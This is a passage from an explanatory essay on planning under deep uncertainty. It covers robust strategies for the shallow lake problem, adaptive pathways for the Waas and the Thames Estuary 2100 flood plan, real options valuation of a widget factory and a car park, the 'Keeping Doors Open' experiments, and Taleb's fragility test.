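with another 0.25 added each year once $X_t$ passes the critical level, because the lake bed starts to release phosphorus of its own. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year that the lake is murky.

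On the best evidence, the critical level is about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A town that trusts this evidence completely should adopt what Lempert and Collins call Strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31 and adjusts as the town learns more. The course exercise compares it with the very cautious Strategy G, which starts at about 0.01. The results, as present values over 100 years, were as follows.

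| | Critical level 0.9 | Critical level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| Strategy G | 7.3 | −17.4 |

Strategy A fails even though it is adaptive. The lake starts at 0.125, and the first year's pollution takes it to about 0.44. If the critical level is 0.3, the lake passes it before the town has learned anything. Even if the town then stopped all pollution ($L_t = 0$), the lake would settle at about 0.44, still above the critical level, because of the extra 0.25 a year.

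The town gives up more for robustness than the shipper does. When the evidence is right, Strategy G earns less than half of what Strategy A would have. Strategy G is still the better choice unless the town is about 97% confident in the evidence (odds of about 37 to 1), because choosing G loses 8 if the evidence is right, while choosing A loses 293 if it is wrong.

These figures are rough because the instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and had to read Strategy G's settings off a chart. The exercise also reduces the town's uncertainty about the critical level to two extreme values, 0.9 and 0.3. In tests of the values in between, Strategy A's regret goes above 12, the level Lempert and Collins suggest as acceptable, only if the critical level is below 0.6.

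In the original study, Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust plan: one that gives up some optimal performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, one that does well enough over a wide range of futures, and one that keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that such strategies may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough policies to choose from. They also thought robust methods captured the spirit of the precautionary principle (avoid serious harm even before anyone has proved the danger) while fixing some of its shortcomings.

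The course exercise illustrates the second condition well because it offers the town only a bold plan and a cautious one, with no policies in between. The town therefore has to give up half its gains to be safe.

### What makes the price high or low

The shipper's 0.57% bound on the chance of overloading depends on the errors being independent. The expected weights ran from 20 to 29 and the ship could carry 4,000, so a budget of 36.8 holds back at most about 107 units of capacity. If the shipper's scale is faulty and every item is 3% heavier than expected, a full load exceeds its expected weight by more than that and the ship is overloaded. Each error is well within the 10% that the shipper allowed for, but the bound doesn't apply because the errors are shared. To be safe against a shared error of the full 10%, the shipper needs full protection, which lowers the cargo's value by 5.5%.

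How much a planner gives up for robustness also depends on how well the alternatives to the best plan perform. When many plans do almost equally well in the forecast future, a planner can move to a safer one and lose little, as the shipper does by leaving the least valuable items behind. McInerney and his co-authors describe the opposite case as "dancing on the top of a needle". The optimal plan does much better than similar plans, but it performs badly if an estimate is slightly wrong. A plan that tolerates larger errors may then be worth choosing, though the planner has to accept a worse result in the forecast future.

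Robustness costs less when there are more plans to choose from, and the number of plans sometimes depends on geography. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, planned the delivery of relief supplies after a typhoon when roads might fail. Their method finds the roads that carry too much of the traffic and penalizes them in the model until the plan spreads deliveries over other routes. This adds little to the cost of delivery where the network has many routes, but a lot where there is only one detour.

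Planners can sometimes improve the trade-off between performance and robustness by redesigning the problem. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a stock-ordering problem in which robustness greatly reduced performance, and shows how measuring what the plan is most sensitive to can guide a redesign. In that case, a return contract, which is an agreement to take back unsold goods, improved the trade-off. The paper also gives an example in which a plan made with a budget of uncertainty, and so protected against one set of possible errors, was less robust against a different set than a plan fitted directly to the data.

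## The Thames and the Rhine delta: plans that change course on a signal

The shipper has to load the whole ship at once, but a city that needs protection from the sea can build some of its defences now and the rest later. Planners can therefore also lower the price of robustness by putting off the expensive parts until they know more about whether the city needs them. The adaptive plans for the Inland Empire did this with a single trigger, the five-year average of the water reserve. Flood planners in Britain and the Netherlands have worked out much longer chains of decisions, some running past 2100.

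Their best-known method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, grew partly out of Dutch frustration with forecasts. When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, the government had to change its regulations and update every strategic plan based on the old ones. It wanted plans that depended less on any one set of scenarios. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Like robust decision making, it runs the analysis backward. Planners first ask how much change a measure can withstand, and only then when that much change might arrive.

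A measure reaches its adaptation tipping point when it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen by 1 metre. The sea will reach that limit in 200 years if it rises by 5 millimetres a year, or in 100 years if it rises by 10. New climate scenarios change the date but not the limit, which depends on the wall and what stands behind it. The date only has to be roughly right, and Haasnoot and colleagues accept an estimate such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

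### Dating a tipping point on the Waas

Researchers often demonstrate the method on the Waas, a fictitious river in a lowland resembling the Netherlands. In dry spells the river becomes too shallow for ships, on average for 29 days a year over the past 25 years. The planners first define success as a measurable target, which here is to keep closures to shipping below 2% of the year, or about 7 days. A policy fails if it misses that target four years in a row.

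To estimate when each measure would fail, the researchers took three climate scenarios (no change, moderate change, and one with much drier summers) and generated ten artificial 100-year weather records for each. They then tested every measure against all 30 records in a fast simulation model, starting in 2000, and noted when it failed.

| Measure | When it stops meeting the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2003 |
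| Medium-sized ships | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | Much later in the century, and sooner if summers become much drier |
| Small-scale dredging and medium-sized ships | Not before 2100, even with much drier summers |
| Small ships, or large-scale dredging | Not within 100 years in any future |

The planners then link the measures in a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point. The planners can change lines at stations, but they can't travel backwards. A scorecard beside the map compares the routes on cost and side effects.

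On the Waas, switching to medium-sized ships first would help for only a year. Some routes that would last a century cost a lot at the start, or involve heavier dredging than is needed yet, and they leave fewer choices later. The preferred plan is to begin with small-scale dredging and decide afterwards between heavier dredging, small ships, and adding medium-sized ships. It also includes cheap preparations that keep those options open, such as finding places to dump the dredged soil.

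The 2% limit affects this result as much as the climate does. If the planners had tolerated 10%, or about 36 days a year, the river's historical average would have met the limit and there would have been no hurry to act. A pathway map has the same weakness as satisficing, because its dates are only as meaningful as the threshold used to set them.

Finally, the planners choose what to monitor and how large a change should prompt action. If a measure will fail in year $T$, and its replacement takes $L$ years to plan and build, they have to decide by

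$$T - L.$$

A signal that appears only when the old measure fails is therefore $L$ years late.

### How it compares with robust decision making

In 2016 Jan Kwakkel, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Warren Walker applied pathways and robust decision making to the same invented problem, based on a stretch of river in the Rhine delta. They concluded that the methods complement each other. Robust decision making was good at finding the conditions in which a plan fails and at making trade-offs visible, while pathways gave planners a natural way to deal with those failures over time. They also found robust decision making open-ended, because the analyst must make many choices with little guidance.

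All three had helped to invent the pathways method, and a comparison on one imaginary river shows how the methods differ in use, not which leads to better river management. Still, the conclusion is believable, because finding a measure's tipping point is much like scenario discovery. The pathways method adds planning for what comes after that point. The Inland Empire study specified what the agency should do when its reserve ran low, but a pathways analyst would also have asked when those extra measures would stop working and what could replace them.

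### The plan for the Thames

Thames Estuary 2100 is probably the most fully developed plan of this kind. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. According to the agency's monitoring report *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people and residential property worth £321 billion. They include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London that has operated since the early 1980s. The walls upstream of the barrier keep out ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when a higher tide is coming. Downstream, where the barrier gives no protection, the walls are higher.

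The system has two tipping points because it can fail in two ways. First, the barrier could become too low. It has to hold back a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, and that tide gets higher as the sea rises. Second, the barrier could have to close too often for engineers to maintain the gates, so the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The barrier closes whenever a tide threatens to spill over the upstream walls, so planners can reduce closures and extend its life by adding half a metre to a river wall several miles away.

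The agency bases its current deadlines on the highest of the official 2018 projections, a sea level rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100, and tests them against other scenarios. The original study also considered a much more extreme rise of 2.7 metres in the highest water levels by 2100. If the projections change, only the deadlines for raising the walls change, not the height each wall must reach at each stage.

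The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven routes for the later part of the century. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, or let four marshes store flood water and upgrade it later. It could build a new barrier downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three routes would each put a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships at the current site, Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. These cost more, and current projections don't justify them, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever route it takes first. By then the gates may have to close so often that ships would need locks to get through.

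Every five years the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, barrier closures and the number of people at risk. It updates the whole plan at least every ten years.

### What the reviews changed

The first full update came out in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains the changes to the main deadlines, which are now as follows.

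| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency still needs the successor by the same date, but it now allows 30 years to plan and build it instead of 20, so $T$ stayed the same and $L$ grew. The agency also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so that work must start between 2025 and 2030 to meet the 2040 deadline. In an adaptive plan, estimates of construction time can be wrong as easily as estimates of sea level, and errors in construction time are harder to notice because no gauge measures them.

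The upstream walls are the clearest case of a deadline that moved because of the water. This was expensive, since paying a bill 15 years sooner raises its present value by about 56% at a discount rate of 3% a year. But it is doubtful that a signal observed in the river prompted the change. Sea-level rise at Southend did accelerate, to about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018 against an average of 1.4 since 1911, but *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the original plan had anticipated such rates. The number of barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase. Some 93% of the river flows that the agency analysed had risen over 30 years, but the agency could not tell whether this was a lasting trend or natural variation.

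Mostly, the calculation had changed. The agency had adopted higher figures for future sea-level rise and today's spring tides, along with a new model, built with the oceanographer Ivan Haigh, that simulates many possible years to project how often the barrier will close. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, credit the model with the move from 2065 to 2050, partly because it allows for tidal cycles that raise the number of closures in some years. In its press release, the Environment Agency cited both accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models.

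None of this counts against the plan, because the agency had always meant to review the projections along with the river. But it does suggest that adaptive planners still need forecasts, because they have to know whether a measure will fail within the time it takes to replace it. For the Thames Barrier, that means forecasting about 30 years ahead, which is easier than forecasting the climate of 2100.

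The plan has also stayed on the same pathway. The agency concluded that it was still the right one and brought forward some of the scheduled steps. In 2012 the agency favoured two options, an upgraded barrier and a new one at Long Reach, but the 2023 update gave the others equal standing again because the costs and benefits of all the options had become much more similar.

### Late signals and false alarms

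The agency would learn almost nothing from a decade without the kind of extreme storm tide that the defences exist to stop. The chance of a 1-in-1,000-year tide in any given decade is about 1%, and if a higher sea made such tides three times as likely, the chance would still be only 3%. For this reason, Haasnoot and others argued in later work that the official standard is often a poor thing to monitor, and that planners should look for a less noisy indicator, even if nobody has set a policy target for it. Mean sea level is a good candidate, but to use it, planners have to trust a model that connects the average level of the sea to its rare extremes.

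Barrier closures are more common than great storms, but their number still varies widely from year to year. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, exactly the limit, but no more than 24 times in any other year up to 2020. If the agency had promised to act the first time closures reached 50, it would have started raising walls after one exceptional year. It uses an average instead, which avoids this mistake but makes it slower to react.

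A slow reaction may already be a problem. *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency РИА Новости, summarises an August 2026 Financial Times report that quoted unnamed officials. They thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because heavy use had worn it out faster than expected and got in the way of repairs. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035, which would bring the barrier to its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

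Haigh had given similar dates in the press article *Before the flood*. He was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, forecast tides more accurately and at some point raised London's walls. If closures for river floods continued, he thought it would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035. The agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, which leaves no margin even if the later of those dates is right.

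Subtracting 30 years from 2050 or 2060 puts the decision between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years earlier than in the plan. The agency's official deadline is still 2070, and the anonymous officials may be wrong. If they are right, much of the time to act had already passed when the warning came.

Defenders of pathways can fairly reply that $L$ is partly under the planners' control. The agency can build sooner if it secures land and prepares designs before choosing a route. It can also raise the upstream walls early to reduce the strain on the barrier. And a fixed plan drawn up in 2012 would have rested on the same mistaken assumptions about wear, with no review to catch them. The reply is weaker when damage is sudden and permanent, as it could be for the town by the lake. Pathways suit problems that develop slowly compared with the time needed to respond, as sea-level rise usually does.

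### Who has to act

The people who monitor the estuary for signals may not own its flood walls. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences by number, or 39% by length. In London, an Act of 1879 lets it repair a neglected wall and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. One indicator crossed its threshold in the 2021 review, when the share of defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5%, below the 98% target. The agency gave priority to repairing its own substandard walls and committed to working with the other owners on theirs.

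The TE2100 Advisory Group wrote to the environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, asking for a legal footing for the plan in the planning system, a long-term source of money and a government review of the walls that others own. The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and drought, already has much of what the group wanted. Its planners helped to develop pathways and adopted them, and since 2012 a law has given the programme its own commissioner and a dedicated fund. The fund matters for an adaptive plan because a government that must find the money after the signal arrives can easily decide that the signal is ambiguous. In its first six-yearly review, in 2020, the Dutch programme kept its main strategies and adjusted the details, so it offers no example of a dramatic change of route either.

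Routes can also close while planners wait. The number of homes in the Thames plan area grew by 17% between 2009 and the 2021 review, and every new home makes it harder to give land back to the river. In west London, people whom the barrier now protects from smaller river floods will need other arrangements by 2035. If they resist, the agency may find it hard to stop closing the barrier for those floods, and Haigh's later dates depend on its doing so. Supporters of pathways reply that any plan can get stuck like this, and that a map at least shows which decisions will be hard to reverse. That helps if someone with authority uses the map, which is presumably why the advisory group wanted it backed by law.

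The evidence so far on whether such plans work is about procedure. The Environment Agency has kept up its monitoring, with reviews in 2016 and 2021, and in August 2026 it added a summary of the third review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). It has also moved deadlines when its analysis supported doing so, which is more than many long-term plans achieve. It is unclear whether London is better off than it would have been under a fixed plan, because that alternative can't be observed. Haasnoot and colleagues tried their own method on a computer model of the Rhine delta and concluded that it was worth testing further.

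### Land that has to wait

The Environment Agency will need rights to land for every route until it chooses one. It is looking for sites within areas of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 square kilometres at Gravesend Reach, and it would also need the four marshes for flood storage. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so keeping it free means giving up whatever else people would have built there. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* allows suitable temporary uses in the meantime, which reduces this loss a little.

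The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan at £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate. The total combines land with maintenance, building and new habitat, so it doesn't show how much the agency is paying to keep its choices open.

It is also unclear how much the agency should be willing to pay. The four routes without locks have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. If they would stay that close in every future, the agency could pick one today, release the rest of the land and lose very little. Waiting is worthwhile only if something the agency learns before 2040 about the sea, the wear on the gates or the reliability of flood forecasts is likely to put one route well ahead of the others.

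## A car park that can grow: real options

Financial traders have long had to work out what keeping a choice open is worth, as the Environment Agency must for its land along the Thames. A call option on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it and keep the difference. If not, the holder loses only what the option cost. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out how to price these contracts around 1973, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. *Real options in engineering economy education* credits Stewart Myers of MIT with seeing that firms' investments create options too, and with coining the term "real options".

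A firm that owns a building plot, a patent or an oil field has the right, but no obligation, to spend money developing it. The cost of building a factory corresponds to a share option's exercise price, and the value of the finished factory to the share price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this right matters whenever a firm can't get its money back but can delay spending it. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest if the net present value is positive, meaning that the future income, discounted to today, is worth more than the cost. That rule compares investing now with never investing, and ignores the possibility of investing later.

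### What a year's wait is worth

The standard example comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal chance, and stay there for ever. At 10% interest, an income of $x$ a year for ever, starting next year, is worth $10x$ today, so investing now is worth

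$$-1600 + 200 + 10\times 200 = 600.$$

If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the investment is worth

$$\tfrac12\left(10\times 300 - \frac{1600}{1.1}\right) \approx 773.$$

The option to wait is therefore worth about 173. If the price falls, waiting spares the firm a loss of 400. If the price rises, waiting costs it about 55, because it loses the first year's income of 200 but saves about 145 by paying for the factory a year later. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the option's value is half of 400 minus half of 55.

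A firm with a perfect forecast would build at once if the price was about to rise and would otherwise never build. This strategy is worth 800 on average, so the forecast is worth 200 to a firm that must decide today, but only 27 to one that can wait.

More uncertainty makes the option more valuable, as changing the size of the price movement shows.

| Next year's price | Invest now | Wait a year | Value of the option to wait |
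|---|---|---|---|
| 150 or 250 | 600 | 545 | 0 |
| 100 or 300 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 50 or 350 | 600 | 1,023 | 423 |

The average price is 200 in every row, so investing now is always worth 600. A wider spread raises the firm's income in the good case, but a firm that has waited loses nothing in the bad case, however far the price falls, because it doesn't build. (Mathematicians call this kind of payoff convex.) In the first row the factory is worth building even at the lower price, so learning the price wouldn't change the firm's decision.

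In most markets the uncertainty never ends, so the firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. In Pindyck's model, the value of the finished factory fluctuates at random, and the firm should build once that value reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}},$$

where $I$ is the construction cost, $r$ the interest rate and $\sigma$ the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in value. (This version of $\beta$ assumes that the factory pays out a share $r$ of its value each year.) With interest at 4% and volatility at 20%, $\beta$ is 2, so the firm should not build a $100 million factory until it would be worth $200 million. If volatility is 30%, the formula raises the threshold to about $276 million; Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, gives 272.

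Uncertainty can therefore make a firm's investment opportunities more valuable and also lead the firm to invest less. Pindyck used this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

The right to abandon a project has value too. Suppose a firm could earn 11 in a new market this year and either 0 or 44 next year, with equal probability. If it had to commit to two annual payments to take part, it would pay at most about 17 a year. If it could leave after the first year, it would pay up to 22 a year, because it would make the second payment only if the market turned out well.

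### A smaller garage with stronger columns

*Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) puts a value on the right to expand. Its example is based on the car parks at Bluewater, a shopping centre in England, which were built with columns strong enough to support extra floors.

The forecast is for 750 cars on opening day, rising to about 1,700 after 20 years. Each floor holds 200 cars. A space costs $16,000 to build, or more on the higher floors, and $2,000 a year to run, whether or not anyone parks in it. A space in use brings in $10,000 a year. The land costs $3.6 million a year, and the discount rate is 12%.

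If the forecast is exactly right, the best size is six floors, with a net present value of $6.24 million. In 2,000 simulated futures, where demand could be up to 50% above or below the forecast and also varied from year to year, the six-floor garage was worth an average of $2.87 million.

The value fell because a full garage can't take more cars. Six floors hold 1,200 cars, so demand of 1,200 brings in $12 million a year. If demand is equally likely to be 600 or 1,800, it still averages 1,200, but revenue is either $6 million or $12 million, an average of only $9 million. If $V(D)$ is the garage's value when demand is $D$, and $E$ stands for the average over the futures, then

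$$E[V(D)] < V(E[D]).$$

A five-floor garage has a slightly higher expected value than the six-floor one, at $2.94 million, because it has fewer spaces to stand empty.

The flexible design starts with four floors on stronger footings and columns, and the owner adds a floor whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running. The stronger structure adds 5%, or about $0.69 million, to the initial construction cost. The results, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

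| | Six floors | Four floors, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial construction cost | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Expected value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Close to the worst result | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Close to the best result | 13.78 | 14.80 |

The flexible garage is better in every row. De Neufville and his co-authors value its flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between the two garages' expected values.

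That figure overstates how much of the gain comes from handling uncertainty. The forecast is for only 1,015 cars in the third year, so the sixth floor would be almost empty until the fourth year. At a 12% discount rate, delaying its $4.68 million cost by three years saves about $1.35 million, roughly twice the price of the stronger columns. The owner would gain that even if the forecast were certain. Six floors is the best size only for a garage built all at once, so part of the improvement, as in the Inland Empire, comes from correcting an ordinary planning mistake.

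### Where the probabilities come from

Financial pricing also gives a value of 773 for the option to build the widget factory. Suppose the firm sells 8.5 widgets short, meaning that it borrows them, sells them and must buy them back next year. If the price rises, the right to build is worth 1,700 and the widgets cost 2,550 to buy back. If it falls, the right is worth nothing and the widgets cost 850. The combined position is worth −850 either way, so it carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. With the cost of borrowing the widgets included, this condition implies that the option is worth 773.

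This appeals to a planner who distrusts forecasts. Pindyck points out that an undeveloped oil field can be valued without forecasting the oil price, using what a developed field is worth today and how much that value fluctuates. But the analyst still has to know the size of those fluctuations and find something on the market whose price moves exactly as the project's value does. Oil companies can use the price of oil, but the maker of an entirely new product may have nothing to use. The firm can still compare the expected values of investing and waiting, but Pindyck concedes that the right discount rate can then be derived from theory only with strong assumptions about people's preferences.

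There is no market in future parking demand either, and de Neufville and colleagues say that volatility figures have no obvious parallel in engineering. Their spreadsheet doesn't need a matching asset, but they had to assume how far demand might stray from the forecast, which makes this a case of risk in Knight's sense rather than deep uncertainty.

Kwakkel (2020) argues in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning* that the method is unsuitable for climate adaptation, for three reasons. Analysts rarely have a clear baseline plan without options, and changing the baseline changes the value of the option. Probabilities are meaningless over the long periods involved. The expected value may not match the outcome in any of the scenarios it averages.

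The last of these is the weakest, because it applies to every average. The factory that waits also never makes its average of 773, since it makes about 1,545 or nothing. The choice of baseline matters more. Compared with the five-floor garage, for example, the value of flexibility drops from $2.25 million to $2.18 million, and the change could be much larger for a flood plan with no obvious fixed alternative.

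Kwakkel's objection to the probabilities is serious if the aim is a precise value, but less so if a rough idea of the odds is enough to choose, as with the sea wall. In the widget example, waiting is better than investing now unless the chance of a price rise is above 88%. *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation* (2020) defends the method, provided analysts design it around the actual decision, and distinguishes the traditional version, which works with risks, from one that works with scenarios. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* describes planners in New Zealand using real options in a flood plan and a coastal strategy, both built on adaptive pathways over 100 years.

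### What can go wrong while waiting

Buying an option can be the right decision even if the option expires unused, just as buying fire insurance can be right in a year without a fire. The money is still lost, and a course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare calls flexibility that nobody turns out to need "money down the drain". The Portuguese government paid for extra steel in a bridge over the Tagus in case it ever wanted to run trains across, and many years later engineers added a railway. If the trains had never come, the government would have lost the cost of the steel, but it might still have been right to buy it.

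A firm that waits may also lose its opportunity. Pindyck gives the examples of a rival entering a market with room for only one firm, and of a patent or mineral lease running out. If there is a chance $k$ that the widget firm loses its opportunity during the year, waiting is worth only $773(1-k)$, which is less than 600 once $k$ is above about 22%. Waiting also helps only if the firm learns something in the meantime. With some research programmes, a firm can find out how difficult the work is only by starting to spend on it, which is a reason to start early. A firm may instead hope to learn from other firms' attempts, but if every firm waits for the others, nobody invests.

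Managers may also use an option badly. Waiting is worth 773 only if the firm doesn't build when the price falls. If it waits a year and then builds regardless, perhaps because someone has already promised the factory to a division head, the investment is worth only 545, less than if the firm had built at once. Direct evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. In a survey reported in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, financial executives acknowledged that divisions try to build empires and lobby wastefully for capital. Managers with those habits would probably expand too readily and abandon projects too late. The garage simulation leaves out this problem because its owner adds floors by a fixed rule.

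### Few firms do the calculation

In 2001 two advocates of real options predicted that the method would become the central paradigm for investment decisions within ten years. *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of chief financial officers in Norway, Denmark and Sweden, taken after the ten years had passed. Of the 384 who replied, 23 (6%) said their company used real options, and none used them as its main technique. Net present value, the rule that real options were supposed to correct, was used by 74%. Use of real options was highest among energy companies, at 24%, which makes sense for firms with large irreversible projects and traded products. An earlier US survey had found that 14.3% used the method. *Management views on real options in capital budgeting* (Baker, Dutta and Saadi, 2011) found 36 users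 among 214 firms in Canada (16.8%), which put real options last of nine techniques.

Ignorance explains much of this. Some 70% of the Scandinavian respondents were unfamiliar with the method, and the Canadian managers also blamed a lack of expertise. Andres, Fuente and Sanmartin (2015) analysed a survey of 140 Spanish firms and suggest that managers' incentives may matter more. The surveys may also understate how often firms think about flexibility, because Horn and colleagues asked about a formal tool, and a developer can pay for stronger columns without calculating an option value. We can't tell from these usage figures whether firms that do the calculation make better investments.

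### Paying to keep doors open

Without a calculation, people have to judge by instinct what an open option is worth, and they may value it too highly. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game. Players had 100 clicks and three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room paid a few cents at random, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, each click shrank the two unused doors, and a door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good.

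In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay. Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.70 times on average and gave up 14% of their possible earnings, compared with 7.47 times and 8% for the other players. Shin and Ariely don't call this irrational, because the players didn't know what the rooms paid and had some reason to explore.

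In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely let some players practise first and told others that the rooms paid the same on average. Players in these groups switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door had about as much effect as before. The effect also persisted when some players were charged an extra 3 cents for each switch. The rooms in that experiment paid 10 cents a click on average, so the charge raised the cost of switching by about 30%, rather than doubling it as Shin and Ariely say.

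In the last experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door without penalty. They had no reason to keep doors from vanishing, since they could return to any room as easily as players whose doors never vanished. They still switched rooms 10.38 times on average, close to the 12.76 of players who lost doors permanently and well above the 6.06 of players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued the flexibility it gave them.

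These experiments were small, and little money was at stake. The last one divided 91 people among five versions of the game, and a perfect score in the first experiment was worth about $3. A firm deciding whether to renew a patent has more money at risk and more time to think, so its managers may be less prone to the mistake. But they may also be more attached to the patent than the players were to the doors in the game.

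## Tail-risk hedging and the argument for antifragility

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thinks it is a mistake to spend effort on forecasting shocks instead of changing what a shock would do. In his book *Antifragile* (2012), he argues that it is far easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that might break it. Farnam Street's *A Definition of Antifragile and its Implications* quotes his test, under which something is antifragile if random events bring it more upside than downside. Taleb coined the word because he knew of no exact opposite of "fragile".

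This holds up well as a claim about detection, but it is much less useful for deciding what an investor should buy, as the funds that sell protection against market crashes show.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose two firms each earn $20 million a year when oil costs $80 a barrel. One is an oil producer that can open extra wells when the price is high, and the other is an airline that can't easily raise its fares. Their earnings, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

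| Oil price | Producer | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10 | 30 |
| $80 | 20 | 20 |
| $100 | 50 | −30 |

If the price is $60 half the time and $100 the other half, it still averages $80, but the producer now earns 30 on average and the airline earns nothing. A planner who looked only at the average price would see no difference between the firms.

The producer's earnings are a convex function of the oil price, meaning that their graph bends upwards, and the airline's are concave. The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen showed in 1906 that for any convex function $f$ and any uncertain quantity $X$,

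$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X]).$$

For a concave function the inequality reverses, as it did for the garage with a fixed number of floors. Jensen's inequality holds whatever the probabilities are, and Taleb's claim depends on this. Someone who knows the airline's costs can tell that a more variable oil price would hurt it, without knowing whether the price will rise or fall.

They don't show which firm will earn more. If oil settles at $60, the fragile airline earns three times as much as the producer. The inequality only compares a variable input with a steady one that has the same average, and that average may be wrong.

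A response can also be convex in one range and concave in another. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, measure the effect of variability around a particular point $x$ by moving the input up and down by $\lambda$:

$$\frac{f(x+\lambda)+f(x-\lambda)}{2}-f(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\lambda^2}{2}f''(x).$$

They apply this to cancer treatment. If the benefit of a drug is convex around the usual dose, giving 120% of the dose and then 80% works better than giving 100% twice. If the benefit is concave, equal doses are better. They cite one experiment on living tumours in which weekly doses of a drug shrank them more than daily doses with the same total.

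### A test that needs no odds

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, define fragility as how sensitive losses beyond some breaking point are to the variability of whatever causes them. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks but breaks at one large one, so a wider spread of knocks is more likely to break it even if their average force stays the same. They prove that, under certain conditions, a result is more fragile than the input it depends on if its response to that input is concave on the loss side.

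This gives a simple test. The analyst takes an estimate, moves one input up and down by the amount it usually varies, and compares the average of the two new results with the original. If $f$ is a loss and $d$ the size of the move, the test looks at

$$H = \frac{f(p+d)+f(p-d)}{2f(p)}.$$

When $H$ is above 1, the original estimate understates the loss. In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment usually varies by about one percentage point, and the deficit would be 75 billion at 8% and 550 billion at 10%. These two deficits average 312.5 billion, so $H$ is about 1.56 and the government should expect a deficit more than 50% larger than its forecast.

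They suggest the same check for banks. If a regulator tests a bank against a 15% fall in the stock market, it should also ask for the results at 10% and 20%. If the bank's position worsens more between 15% and 20% than it improves between 15% and 10%, the bank probably has larger risks in more severe falls. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, got into trouble a few days after passing a stress test.

The test doesn't need a precise model. Taleb and Douady compare it to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. The model must still get the shape of the response right, and they acknowledge that the test can't detect an error caused by leaving out an important variable. Robust decision making has the same limitation. Taleb and Douady also claim that the test outperforms the usual measures of financial risk, but they support this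 with argument and worked examples, not a trial on real portfolios.

In both papers, an antifragile exposure must gain from variability and have limited losses from bad outcomes, so the absence of fragility isn't enough. The oil producer wouldn't be antifragile if a price of $20 would ruin it, however well it did between $60 and $100.

### The barbell

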